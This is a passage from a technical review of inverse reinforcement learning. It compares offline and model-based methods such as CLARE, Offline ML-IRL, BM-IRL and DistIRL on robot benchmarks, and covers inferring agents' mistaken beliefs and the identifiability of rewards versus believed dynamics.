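CLARE sets the weights using a threshold on the ensemble's uncertainty about a step's outcome. Expert steps below the threshold keep their normal weight, and those above it lose all of theirs. CLARE then divides the lost weight equally among all the steps below the threshold, both expert and medium-quality. Suppose there are 5,000 expert steps and a million medium-quality ones, and 2,000 of the expert steps are above the threshold. Then 40 per cent of the total weight moves to a pool that consists almost entirely of medium-quality behaviour,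 and the learned reward favours that behaviour too.

Zeng and colleagues blame this kind of mixing for CLARE's poor scores. Some of Yue and colleagues' own results for CLARE are consistent with this explanation. On HalfCheetah, with 5,000 expert and 5,000 medium steps, CLARE scored 4,889, close to the medium data's 4,668 and far below the expert data's 10,749. With 50,000 medium steps, increasing the expert data from 5,000 to 100,000 steps raised the score from 4,978 to 11,122.

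Mixing can't be the whole explanation. A policy that copied the medium data perfectly would score thousands on HalfCheetah, but CLARE scored 841 in the 2023 comparison. It did even worse with the medium-expert data, which contain far more good behaviour. Zeng and colleagues also suggest that CLARE is trained to match how often each state appears in the data, and that doing this inside an inaccurate dynamics model can produce a poor reward. Tuning may also have contributed. In one of Yue and colleagues' HalfCheetah tests, scores ranged from 453 to 1,119 when only the uncertainty threshold was changed.

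In CLARE's own paper, a baseline similar to Offline ML-IRL also did badly. It ran a cautious offline algorithm inside ordinary maximum-entropy IRL and never scored above 114 on any of the four robots. But it had only 10,000 steps of data in those tests, while Offline ML-IRL had far more in its own (a million in the medium dataset, for example). Both approaches seem very sensitive to the amount and mix of data, so one team's ranking may not hold on another team's datasets.

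### Newer offline methods drop the dynamics model

*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* presents DistIRL, a recent offline competitor for which a direct comparison is available. DistIRL learns a range of possible rewards for each state and action. It has no dynamics network and instead trains a value network directly on recorded steps, so whatever it learns about how the environment responds is mixed into its estimates of future reward.

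The two methods perform about equally well on the ordinary versions of the three robot tasks. DistIRL scored 3,411 on Hopper and 4,570 on Walker2d, compared with 3,347 and 4,201 for Offline ML-IRL in 2023. On HalfCheetah, DistIRL scored 7,779, which rose to 11,239 when it had as much data as Offline ML-IRL.

The gap is much larger on tasks that involve risk. In one, HalfCheetah has a one-in-ten chance of losing 70 points at each step it runs above a set speed, and the expert learned to avoid such losses. DistIRL scored 3,469, near the expert's 3,540, while Offline ML-IRL scored 826 and even behaviour cloning reached 2,828. The paper attributes Offline ML-IRL's result to its dynamics model, which was trained on data from agents pursuing the ordinary reward. The robot's physics was the same in both cases, so the problem is probably that those data poorly cover the situations in which a cautious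 expert spends its time.

Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, also avoids a dynamics model by training a conservative value network on recorded transitions, and reports higher scores than behaviour cloning and ValueDICE on most of the robots tested. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) replaces the alternation with a sequence of steps that recovers the reward once, at the end. Its final performance is the best or nearly the best in most of the settings tested, but the main tests are a maze and a simulated kitchen, so its scores can't be compared with those in the table.

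Neither DistIRL nor Park's method estimates the dynamics separately. Dropping the dynamics model is sensible for someone who only wants a robot to run, but it leaves a scientist who wants to know how a cell or a patient responds to an action with no estimate of the dynamics to examine.

### Dynamics models that keep learning

Learned dynamics have done well where the learner can act and collect new data. In the method of Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, the dynamics ensemble is refitted throughout training and its predictions become part of the reward:

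$$\hat R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[\phi(s')] - \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi$ is a learned score for how promising a state is. The added terms reward an action for leading to more promising states on average. They don't change which policy is optimal, because the agent loses on leaving a state what it gained on entering it. In a noisy environment, scoring an action by its single observed outcome may reward luck, so this method averages over all the outcomes the model predicts.

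Zhan and colleagues added random noise to the simulated robots and trained a second network to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's, using its output as the signal for the reward. On noisy Walker2d with ten expert runs, their method scored 2,509, while the best of three methods without a dynamics model scored 1,263. With 1,000 expert runs, the advantage disappeared. On HalfCheetah without noise, their method scored 6,510, while one of the other three scored 10,102. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the ensemble couldn't capture the robot's complicated movement and that its errors accumulated from step to step.

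Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) moved from simulation to real robot arms in *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*. Their system, MPAIL2, learns from recordings of the robot's sensor observations during a task, without the actions. One network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how an action will change that list. The system predicts the results of many possible action sequences, scores them with the learned reward and value, and acts on the most promising. The reward network is trained to give higher rewards to demonstrated transitions and lower rewards to transitions from the robot's real experience, whereas Offline ML-IRL compares demonstrations with model-generated runs.

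After less than 40 minutes of training from scratch, MPAIL2 could pick up an object and put it down elsewhere with a success rate of 82 per cent. Behaviour cloning succeeded 12 per cent of the time with the same demonstrations, even though it was also given the actions. Without the planning step, MPAIL2's success rate fell to 16 per cent, and without the dynamics model as well, it fell to zero. The 82 per cent comes from the best saved version of each run, chosen afterwards. The final versions averaged 68 per cent. The robot also had to practise the task, so the method can't be used on a hospital archive or a film of cells, where practice is impossible.

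MPAIL2 updates all its networks as it goes, but the ones that compress and predict observations learn only from what followed each action. When Han and colleagues also let errors in reward and value shape the compression network, its representation collapsed in four of five runs. The reward network then could not distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own attempts, and the number of successes fell by more than half.

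## How do neural networks learn both at once?

In SERD, unlike in MPAIL2, Offline ML-IRL and CLARE, the demonstrator's choices affect the dynamics model, but SERD is practical only when the states fit in a table. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) extended the joint approach to neural networks and to robots with continuous states.

Their method, Bayesian model-based IRL (BM-IRL), learns a reward $R$ and the expert's believed dynamics $\hat T$ together. It looks for the parameters that maximise

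$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s')\sim\text{data}}\Big[\log\pi(a|s)+\lambda\log\hat T(s'|s,a)\Big]$$

One term scores the expert's choices and the other scores the recorded transitions, as in SERD's likelihood. The researcher sets $\lambda$ according to how accurate they assume the expert's beliefs to be. At $\lambda = 0$, the expert can hold any beliefs that make the choices look sensible. As $\lambda$ grows, those beliefs must match the recorded transitions more closely.

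Wei and colleagues treat the second term as a Bayesian prior, an assumption the researcher makes before looking at the choices. This prior is unusual because it depends on the recorded transitions, each of which in effect counts $\lambda$ times. SERD's likelihood is the case $\lambda = 1$, since it uses the same dynamics in both terms and weights them equally.

### The two updates

To make the expert's choices more probable, the method has to raise the $Q$ values of the actions the expert took relative to those of the actions the current policy would take. It estimates the difference by using the learned dynamics to simulate two futures from a recorded state. One starts with the expert's recorded action and the other with an action drawn from the current policy. After that, both follow the current policy.

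The reward update increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert's action}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's action}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

This raises the reward along futures that begin with the expert's choice and lowers it along the others. The dynamics update makes the same comparison with the value of the next state in place of the reward, and adds the fit to the data:

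$$\lambda_1\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert's action}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \bar V(s_t,a_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{policy's action}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \bar V(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big)+\lambda_2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[\log\hat T(s'|s,a)\big]$$

Here $\bar V(s,a)$ is the average value of the next states that $\hat T$ predicts, and the ratio $\lambda_2/\lambda_1$ serves the same purpose as $\lambda$.

The dynamics update shifts the model's predictions towards high-value states after the expert's actions and towards low-value states after the policy's own. The algorithm samples a next state from the model and compares its value with the average for that action. If the action came from the expert, the update makes the state more probable when its value is above average and less probable when it is below. The update is reversed for the policy's actions.

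The two updates overlap in the foraging example. Suppose the current model gives a crossing a one-in-ten chance of success, so its policy leaves the poor patch less often than the recorded animal does. The reward update then raises the rewards for crossing and for eating in the rich patch. The dynamics update raises the probability that a crossing succeeds, because success leads to the patch with the higher value. Either change would bring the predicted rate of crossing up to the recorded rate. Only the $\lambda_2$ term compares the predicted chance of success with the outcomes of the recorded crossings.

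### Planning for the worst case

BM-IRL differs from two-stage estimation even when $\lambda$ is very large and the transitions dominate the fit to the dynamics, because the transitions cover only the actions in the data. For other actions, two-stage estimation uses whatever dynamics the table or network happens to give, while BM-IRL uses those that best explain the expert's choices.

Wei and colleagues worked out what that is from the error term that Zeng and colleagues dropped from the likelihood:

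$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[V(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{T}[V(s')]\big)\Big]$$

This is the gap between the value the learned dynamics predict along the expert's path and the value the true dynamics give there. If the gap is left unchecked, training favors overly optimistic dynamics, because the fit improves when the expert's actions seem to lead to better states than they do. A large $\lambda$ keeps the learned dynamics accurate on that path, so the gap shrinks to nearly zero.

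The remaining objective is that of Offline ML-IRL without its uncertainty penalty, except that the dynamics can now change too. It includes the term $-\mathbb{E}[V(s_0)]$, which is largest when even an ideal agent does badly in the learned environment. Maximizing this term makes the dynamics worse for the agent wherever the data don't constrain them. The policy must then do well under the worst dynamics that still fit the data, so it avoids regions the data don't cover.

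Herman's household robot would probably benefit from this. Its owner never drives it over the carpet, so the method would learn that carpet is terrible to drive on, without having to infer that the owner likes walls. But it would learn the same thing if the owner only wanted to keep the carpet clean. The dynamics learned away from the data are therefore a poor guide to both the real environment and the expert's beliefs about it.

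Wei and colleagues used this analysis to design a second algorithm, robust model-based IRL (RM-IRL). It drops the part of the dynamics update that raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and keeps the part that lowers the value of the policy's simulated runs. It uses the reward update from Offline ML-IRL, so it needs one simulated run per starting state instead of two.

Planning against an adversarial model is an older idea from ordinary reinforcement learning with recorded data. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes it as a zero-sum game between a policy and a dynamics model that must stay within a set of plausible models. In *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the policy is chosen first, and the model is then adjusted to lower the policy's return. That method beat other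 offline algorithms on noisy robot tasks and on simulated control of a fusion reactor. Pessimism about the dynamics can distort the inferred reward in RM-IRL, but not in these two papers, because their data include the rewards.

### The five-by-five grid

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of $\lambda$ in a grid of 25 cells, where an expert travels from the lower left corner to the upper right. Moves always succeed, and diagonal moves are impossible. They recorded 100 trajectories of 50 steps and trained BM-IRL with $\lambda$ at 0.001, 0.5 and 10. For comparison, they trained a two-stage version that fitted the dynamics first, froze them, and then used the same reward update.

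They wrote the reward as the logarithm of a probability for each cell, so that the probabilities over the grid add up to one. A perfect answer puts 1.00 on the goal. The table also adds up the weight on the goal and the two cells next to it:

| Method | Weight on the goal | Weight on the goal and its two neighbours | Impossible diagonal moves in imagined runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
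| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 | many, in random directions |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 0.001$ | 0.21 | 0.39 | many, mostly towards the goal |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.43 | 0.91 | fewer |
| BM-IRL, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.41 | 0.89 | fewest |

The middle column understates the benefit of the stronger prior. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 or 10, nearly all the weight is at most one step from the goal. The two-stage version puts 0.11 on a cell three steps away, and BM-IRL with $\lambda = 0.001$ puts the same amount on a cell six steps away. (There was one trained agent per setting, so the difference between 0.43 and 0.41 means little.)

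Joint estimation with almost no prior therefore did worse than two-stage estimation at finding the goal, and no better at finding its neighbourhood. The impossible moves help explain why. The two-stage version's errors are random because its training doesn't push them in any particular direction. In joint estimation with a weak prior, the dynamics update changes the model so that the expert's actions seem to lead more directly to valuable cells. The dynamics then explain part of the expert's behaviour, so the reward no longer has to single out the goal.

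*RENEW* (2026), which learns dynamics from people's judgements, describes a similar error in a maze. A person who judges imagined runs by how well the agent does the task may prefer one in which it teleports through a wall, because it reaches the goal faster. *RENEW* therefore asks people to judge instead whether the movement is physically believable.

Wei and colleagues say that the $\lambda = 0.001$ agent corresponds roughly to SERD, and treat its poor result as evidence against that method. This seems unfair, because SERD's likelihood gives the transitions a weight of 1. Wei and colleagues did not test that weight, which is between the two settings that worked well. The experiment is better evidence against ignoring the transitions than against SERD.

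The grid experiment doesn't use a neural network either. Its reward and dynamics are both tables, and the diagonal moves are easy to spot in a drawing of the imagined runs. A network that predicts a robot's joint angles could have the same kind of optimism with no such visible sign.

### The robot benchmarks

Wei and colleagues used neural networks on the same three simulated robots as Zeng and colleagues. They trained seven dynamics networks to predict how the state would change, then kept the five that did best on held-out transitions. The reward was a separate network with two hidden layers of 256 units. After each round of policy training, they took one gradient step on the reward and 50 on the dynamics. They set $\lambda_1$ to 0.01 and $\lambda_2$ to 1, which gave the fit to the data a hundred times as much weight as the influence of the expert's choices.

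Wei and colleagues tested BM-IRL and RM-IRL on three robots, using the same three kinds of transition data for each. This gave nine settings, each with ten expert trajectories. BM-IRL or RM-IRL scored highest in six of the nine and came very close to the best score in two more. Wei and colleagues compared them with behaviour cloning, ValueDICE, CLARE and Offline ML-IRL, but took those scores from the earlier paper on Offline ML-IRL rather than rerunning the methods. The expert trajectories may not have been the same, so small differences in score don't mean much.

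The one clear loss was on HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, where Offline ML-IRL did much better. Wei and colleagues suspect that these data cover the expert's movements poorly. If so, a worst-case model would predict bad outcomes for much of what the expert does, and the policy would become too cautious.

BM-IRL beat the simpler RM-IRL in seven settings, but its training was less stable. Its performance alternated between nearly optimal and mediocre. Since the evaluation used the policy from the end of training, the score depended partly on where in this cycle training stopped. On Hopper with medium data, BM-IRL's final scores were lower than RM-IRL's and varied widely, though its peak was about as high. Wei and colleagues attribute the instability to the noisy comparison between two simulated futures and to the dynamics changing while the policy trains in them.

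The methods also don't require designing an uncertainty penalty like the one in Offline ML-IRL, and Wei and colleagues present this as an advantage. But they still had to tune $\lambda_1$. When it was too small, the policy badly exploited errors in the model.

These scores measure how far and how well the robots ran. They don't show that BM-IRL recovered the expert's beliefs, because nobody gave the simulated expert a mistaken belief that the method could find. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the method also assumes that any such mistake is small wherever there are data. To learn about mistaken beliefs, a researcher must assume less about how accurate the beliefs are and constrain them in some other way.

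### Finding mistaken beliefs from known goals

Reddy and colleagues constrained the problem by observing people do tasks whose rewards the researchers already knew. Their method, inverse soft Q-learning, infers the outcome the person expected from each action, so it does not use the actual outcome.

It fits a separate $Q$ function for each task $i$, usually with a small neural network, and one set of believed dynamics $\hat T$ for all the tasks. Training minimises

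$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)}\log\pi_i(a|s)+\frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\Big(Q_i(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{\hat T}\big[R_i(s,a,s')+\gamma V_i(s')\big]\Big)^2$$

The first part is small when the $Q$ functions make the person's actions probable. The second is small when each $Q$ function satisfies the Bellman equation under the believed dynamics, and $\rho$ sets how strictly it must do so. The actions therefore shape the $Q$ functions directly, and the $Q$ functions shape the dynamics through the Bellman equation. This avoids the step that makes SERD slow, which is solving for a new policy every time the dynamics change. In continuous environments, the second part covers only a random sample of states.

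The method needs demonstrations of more than one task. If a person always heads for the same target, a belief that every action leads straight to the target would explain everything they do. This is the same error as the diagonal moves in the grid, and here it occurs even though the reward is known. With several targets, one set of beliefs has to explain movement in many directions. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the believed outcome of an action to states that some real action could reach.

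One experiment tested both ideas on a seven-by-seven grid with simulated users whose controls were mixed up. One user had the same mix-up everywhere, so "left" might always move them down. The other user's mix-up varied between parts of the grid. Accuracy improved with more targets, and the consistent mix-up was much easier to recover. The limit on outcomes helped in the consistent case but had mixed effects in the other.

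In another test, a simulated user steered a point towards a target using four arrow keys. The keys controlled acceleration, but the user acted as if they controlled velocity and the point had no inertia. The method recovered this belief. The $Q$ functions were networks with 32 hidden units, while the believed dynamics were a few coefficients in a linear equation, so a reader can see from the coefficients that the user ignores inertia.

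Reddy and colleagues then used beliefs learned this way to infer rewards that they had not given the method. Ordinary IRL failed on a user with mixed-up controls when it used the real dynamics, but recovered accurate rewards when it used the learned beliefs instead. They also tested a version of SERD that estimated the reward and the mistaken beliefs at the same time, which did better than chance but much worse than their method. The comparison favoured their method, which had already learned the beliefs from tasks with known rewards, but it was still a direct test of joint estimation with unconstrained beliefs. They say their algorithm could in principle work with unknown rewards too, but that this usually makes the right beliefs too hard to find.

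### The lunar lander players

In the experiment with human players, each person made five attempts at each of nine landing sites, which served as nine tasks with known rewards. Seven settings control the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. Reddy and colleagues drew 100 random combinations of these settings and used the method to assign a probability to each. Game speed mattered far more than the other settings, and the players' actions best fit a slower game than the one they were playing.

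A player's beliefs can't be observed directly, so the researchers tested their estimate of those beliefs by using it to help the player. At each moment, a program used the estimate to work out where the player expected an action to take the lander, then chose the real action most likely to take it there. With this help, the 12 players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. When they rated on a seven-point scale whether the game carried out their intended actions, the average was 5.25 with help and 2.75 without it.

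This is good evidence that the estimate is useful, but weaker evidence that it describes what players believe. The help also cut the lander's average speed by 30 per cent, which would make the game easier for anyone with slow reactions, whatever they believed about gravity. Each player's own data led to the same estimate as the pooled data from earlier players, so the method may have found something general about how people play fast games. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding.

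Research on human movement gives another reason for caution. *Learning vs. minding* uses a simple model to show that a person who has learned less about how a system moves can behave exactly like someone who cares differently about effort or error.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards over a family of models

An animal may also be unsure where it is. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Kwon, Schrater and colleagues, 2020) accounts for this uncertainty and infers the reward as well. It starts from a family of possible agents, each with a short list of numbers $\theta$ that describes what the agent finds rewarding, how it thinks its actions work and how noisy its senses are. The researcher writes the family's equations by hand, and only $\theta$ is unknown.

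The method has two stages, though it doesn't split them between dynamics and reward:

1. Train one pair of networks to act well for every agent in the family. The actor chooses an action and the critic estimates its value. Both receive $\theta$ as an input, along with the agent's current estimate of its position and how uncertain that estimate is. Training uses a new random $\theta$ in each episode.
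2. Freeze the networks and search for the $\theta$ that makes the observed animal's actions most probable.

The networks can give an action for any $\theta$, so the second stage doesn't need to train a new policy for each guess. But the experimenter can't see what the animal sees. The method therefore imagines 50 possible sequences of sensory observations, $o^{(1)}$ to $o^{(50)}$, using the current guess at $\theta$. An extended Kalman filter, a standard formula for tracking position from noisy measurements, turns each sequence into position estimates $b$. The method then adjusts $\theta$ to increase

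$$\sum_{l=1}^{50}\sum_t\Big[\log O(o_t^{(l)}|s_t;\theta)+\log\pi(a_t|b_t^{(l)};\theta)\Big]$$

where $O$ is the probability of an observation given the true state. The first term asks whether the animal could plausibly have had those observations, and the second whether it would then have acted as it did. The method repeats this with new imagined observations until $\theta$ settles. The real transitions drop out of the calculation, because the experimenter already knows the true dynamics and they don't depend on $\theta$.

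The test was a simulated version of the "catching fireflies" task. A target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual landscape without landmarks, and the agent has to steer to where it was and stop there. The agent can judge its speed from the moving texture of the ground but never sees its position. In *Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task*, macaques and people did this task with a joystick.

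Kwon and colleagues tested the method only on simulated agents with known $\theta$, and the estimates closely matched the true values for all the parameters. This shows that the fitting procedure works when the agent belongs to the family and plans well according to its own model. A real monkey may do neither, and the method would still return the best-fitting $\theta$.

The result also seems to conflict with the SERD variant's poor performance, since Kwon and colleagues recovered rewards and beliefs together. The difference probably comes from how much freedom each method allows. A table of believed dynamics can change separately in every state, whereas Kwon's agents differ only in a few parameters shared across all states. Wei and colleagues point out that Kwon's method therefore needs a known family of environments to train on, and that inverse soft Q-learning doesn't extend easily to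 continuous actions. BM-IRL has neither limitation, but its believed dynamics are spread over the weights of several networks.

For a scientist, it matters which part of the method is a network. Kwon and colleagues use networks to calculate what an agent would do, but their scientific result is a short list of named quantities. The result of Reddy's lander experiment is also a named quantity, the game speed. *Learning An Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (2023) applies a similar idea to drivers in traffic, where the driver's goal and model of the road may both differ from the standard ones.

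### Varying the goals or the environment

Much recent work simplifies the problem by holding one of the two unknowns fixed and varying the other. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies artificial agents trained to reach many different goals. These agents learn $Q$ values and have no separate dynamics model. The paper's method, P-learning, searches for the dynamics that would make those $Q$ values satisfy the Bellman equation.

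For any state and action, each goal gives one equation: the $Q$ value must equal the sum of each possible next state's reward and discounted value, weighted by that state's probability. When outcomes are random, one goal usually leaves many solutions, and adding goals rules them out. In a maze of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the dynamics almost perfectly when moves always succeeded. Four were enough with random wind, and 20 with random teleporting. This supports Reddy and colleagues' decision to use several tasks, and suggests how many a random environment might need.

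P-learning also worked on Reacher, a simulated robot arm, after training on only four goals, all concerning the arm's position. Letcher and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside the extracted dynamics. These policies reached target speeds almost as well as possible, though the original agent had never been trained to do so.

The opposite approach is to vary the environment. Earlier work proved that demonstrations under sufficiently different dynamics can yield a reward that carries over to new dynamics. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) builds on these proofs with a method that needs far fewer demonstrations because it selects the environment for each new one. An experimenter could vary the dynamics for a monkey in virtual reality by changing how the joystick responds.

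P-learning would be harder to use on a monkey because it needs the agent's $Q$ values, and an observer can recover only $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ from the policy equation. The monkey's choices show how much better one action seemed than another in the same state, but not how good the state itself seemed.

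## Can the data separate what an agent wants from what it expects to happen?

An agent's choices show only how actions compare within a state, so determining the values of the states, $v(s)$, requires other information. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that for any assignment of values to states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

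### A reward for every value function

Take any policy $\pi$ that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state. Then define the reward as

$$f(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{T}[v(s')]$$

An agent with this reward has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its value function. This is the paper's Theorem 1 with the scale of the agent's randomness set to 1.

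The formula comes from solving the policy equation and the Bellman equation together for the reward. To prove that the agent's value function is the chosen $v$, Cao and colleagues look at the state where the agent's values exceed $v$ by the most. The Bellman equation discounts differences in later values by $\gamma$, so this largest excess can be at most $\gamma$ times itself, which is impossible for a positive number. The same argument rules out a shortfall.

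Counting parameters gives the same answer. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, a reward function has $nk$ parameters, but a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent ones because the action probabilities in each state sum to one. The $n$ missing parameters are the values $v(s)$.

Cao and colleagues take the dynamics $T$ as known. However, their proof never uses the fact that $T$ is true, and an agent plans with the dynamics it believes, so the formula also works with any beliefs in place of $T$. For any beliefs and any values, it gives a reward that reproduces the policy exactly. Even an unlimited record of choices therefore gives no information about the believed dynamics unless the observer restricts the reward.

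The intensive-care model of Benac and colleagues has 36 patient states and four treatments. The clinicians' choice probabilities supply 108 independent numbers, but an unrestricted reward has 144, and an unrestricted set of beliefs about the treatments' effects has 5,040.

This argument holds even when the model is a small table and the data are perfect, so it does not depend on neural networks. A person who could interpret every weight in a network would still have to choose among the same explanations.

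### A door between two states

An invented example shows what the theorem allows. An agent is in state A or state B, with a door between them. "Stay" always keeps it where it is, and "go" tries the door. The agent chooses "go" with probability 0.8 in A and "stay" with probability 0.8 in B. The discount factor is 0.9, and the observer picks $v(A)=0$ and $v(B)=2$.

If the agent believes that the door always opens, its reward for going from A is $\log 0.8 + 0 - 0.9\times 2 = -2.02$. If it believes that the door opens half the time, the last term shrinks to 0.9 and the reward is $-1.12$. The full set is:

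| Action | Reward if it believes the door always opens | Reward if it believes the door opens half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Go from A | −2.02 | −1.12 |
| Stay in A | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Stay in B | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Go from B | 0.39 | −0.51 |

In the first column, the agent dislikes moving out of A (compared with staying there) but does it to reach B. In the second, it likes moving out of A for its own sake, which makes up for the poor chance of reaching B. Both agents move out of A exactly 80 per cent of the time, so we can't tell from the record whether an agent dislikes the move but expects to get through the door, or likes the move but doubts it will get through.

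A third explanation also fits. If the observer sets both values to zero, the reward is $\log\pi(a|s)$, which means the agent wants to do exactly what it does. Its beliefs about the door no longer matter because both states are worth the same. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes this as a trivial estimator, which fits any observed behaviour perfectly.

The reluctant agent and the keen one would behave differently from each other if they knew the door was locked. Both actions would then leave either agent in A, so only the actions' immediate rewards would matter. The reluctant agent would try the door 40 per cent of the time and the keen one 62 per cent. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's argument that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. A reward that merely fits past behaviour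 may therefore predict behaviour badly in new circumstances.

For some purposes the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the reward partially identifiable, meaning that the data narrow it down to a set of rewards but not to a single one. If the observer has the right dynamics and the soft-optimal model is correct, every reward in the set ranks all possible policies in the same order. Someone who only wants a robot to do well in the environment where the expert acted can use any of them. Some predictions about changed circumstances are also safe. If someone paid the agent a bonus for going but didn't change the door, all the rewards that fit under one set of beliefs would predict the same response.

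### Restricting the reward

Suppose the agent cares only about where it is, so that its reward depends on the state and not on the action. Going from A and staying in A must then have the same reward, and the agent's preference for going must come entirely from where it expects to end up. If $p$ is the believed chance that the door opens, in either direction, this means

$$\log 4 = \gamma\,p\,\big(v(B)-v(A)\big)$$

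The left-hand side is the log-odds of going against staying, about 1.39. The observer can no longer pick the values freely, because $p$ now fixes the difference between them. Substituting back gives the difference in reward between the two states:

$$R(B)-R(A)=\log 4\left(1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma p}\right)$$

This is 1.54 if the agent believes the door always opens, 1.69 if it believes the door opens half the time, and 2.93 if it believes the door opens one time in ten. The restriction has removed most of the ambiguity, since the agent prefers B in every case. But the less the agent trusts the door, the more it must like B to make the same choices, so we can't determine either from the choices alone.

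The choices also fit a stranger explanation, in which the agent prefers A by 1.54 and has the two controls mixed up, so it thinks "stay" will take it through the door. Reddy and colleagues' simulated users had this kind of mix-up, so an observer can't always dismiss it.

Restricting the reward also makes the agent's choices informative about its beliefs. If the agent had stayed in B only 60 per cent of the time, the log-odds there would be 0.41 instead of 1.39. A state-only reward could then explain this behaviour only if the agent believed the door was 3.4 times as likely to open from A as from B. In general, Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward must satisfy one equation for each alternative action in each state, but has only one unknown per state. Many combinations of beliefs and behaviour therefore have no solution, so the observed behaviour can rule out some beliefs.

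Even with the right dynamics, a state-only reward can't always be recovered. Cao and colleagues show that, in environments without chance, it can be recovered if and only if chains of links connect all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either one, depending on the action. The condition fails if, for example, day and night always alternate whatever the agent does. Adding a constant $c$ to every daytime reward and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from every night-time reward would then leave the agent's choices unchanged.

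A popular neural method builds this restriction into its design. Adversarial IRL, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to Fu and colleagues (2018), trains one network $g$ for the reward and a second network $h$ for the part that depends on future states. It scores each transition with

$$g(s,a)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

If the reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic, $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant at the optimum. Cao and colleagues found that the original conditions did not state the role of actions precisely, and added the condition about linked states. If the reward can depend on the action, a change in $h$ can offset a change in $g$, so many pairs of $g$ and $h$ can again explain the demonstrations equally well.

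Economists often use a different restriction, assuming that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, which supplies the $n$ missing numbers. Lee and colleagues' 2026 study of serialised fiction, described in the same survey, uses quitting as the anchor. Readers who quit get nothing more from the story, so a reward of zero is plausible. With that reward fixed, the researchers could train neural networks on the text of the chapters to estimate what reading on was worth.

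A bad anchor can make the inferred rewards badly wrong, though. In the door example, suppose an observer assumes that staying is worth zero in both states and that the door always opens. The formula then gives a reward of 13.86 for going from A and −13.86 for going from B. These rewards reproduce the behaviour perfectly even if the agent doesn't care about doors and simply likes being in B, so the observer can't detect the mistake from the fit.

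Restrictions of this kind probably explain much of Herman and colleagues' success with SERD. On the satellite map, 400 cells and five actions give 1,600 independent choice probabilities, and SERD had to find only 47 numbers. A unique answer requires at least as many independent probabilities as unknowns, though having enough doesn't guarantee one. Replacing the two reward weights with a flexible network that takes in both state and action would remove the restriction. The network might describe the agent's wishes better, but it could also compensate for any mistake about the agent's beliefs.

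### Adding other evidence

Recorded transitions show what the agent's actions did. A soft-optimal agent tries every action occasionally, so an endless record would reveal the true dynamics if the agent can get from any state to any other. To learn the agent's beliefs from this record, an observer must assume that they match the true dynamics, an assumption economists call rational expectations. SERD makes this assumption, which removes the beliefs from the unknowns but does not further constrain the values $v(s)$.

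Observing the agent in a second environment can determine those values. Cao and colleagues proved that two environments are enough to recover the reward up to a constant if their dynamics differ sufficiently. Each environment gives its own version of the formula for $f$. Since the reward is the same in both, the two versions must agree for every state and action, which gives a set of equations for the unknown values. The dynamics differ sufficiently if these equations leave only a constant undetermined. An open door and a locked door meet this condition. Two environments that are nearly alike may also meet it, but then small errors in the estimated policies can cause large errors in the recovered reward.

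This approach assumes that the agent wants the same things in both environments and knows how each one works. If the agent hadn't noticed the lock, it would still try the door 80 per cent of the time, and an observer who assumed it had noticed would wrongly infer that it values trying the door for its own sake.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an experimenter who studies an animal in a maze can often choose the maze. The agents they consider always take the best action. This makes the reward harder to identify, because rescaling it doesn't change the agent's behavior and two quite different rewards may share the same best actions. An observer who chooses suitable environments can still recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant.

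Two agents with the same reward but different discount factors can serve the same purpose as two environments, because the more patient agent weighs future rewards more heavily against immediate ones. But the observer has to know both discount factors and be confident that the agents want the same things, which seems difficult to establish for two animals.

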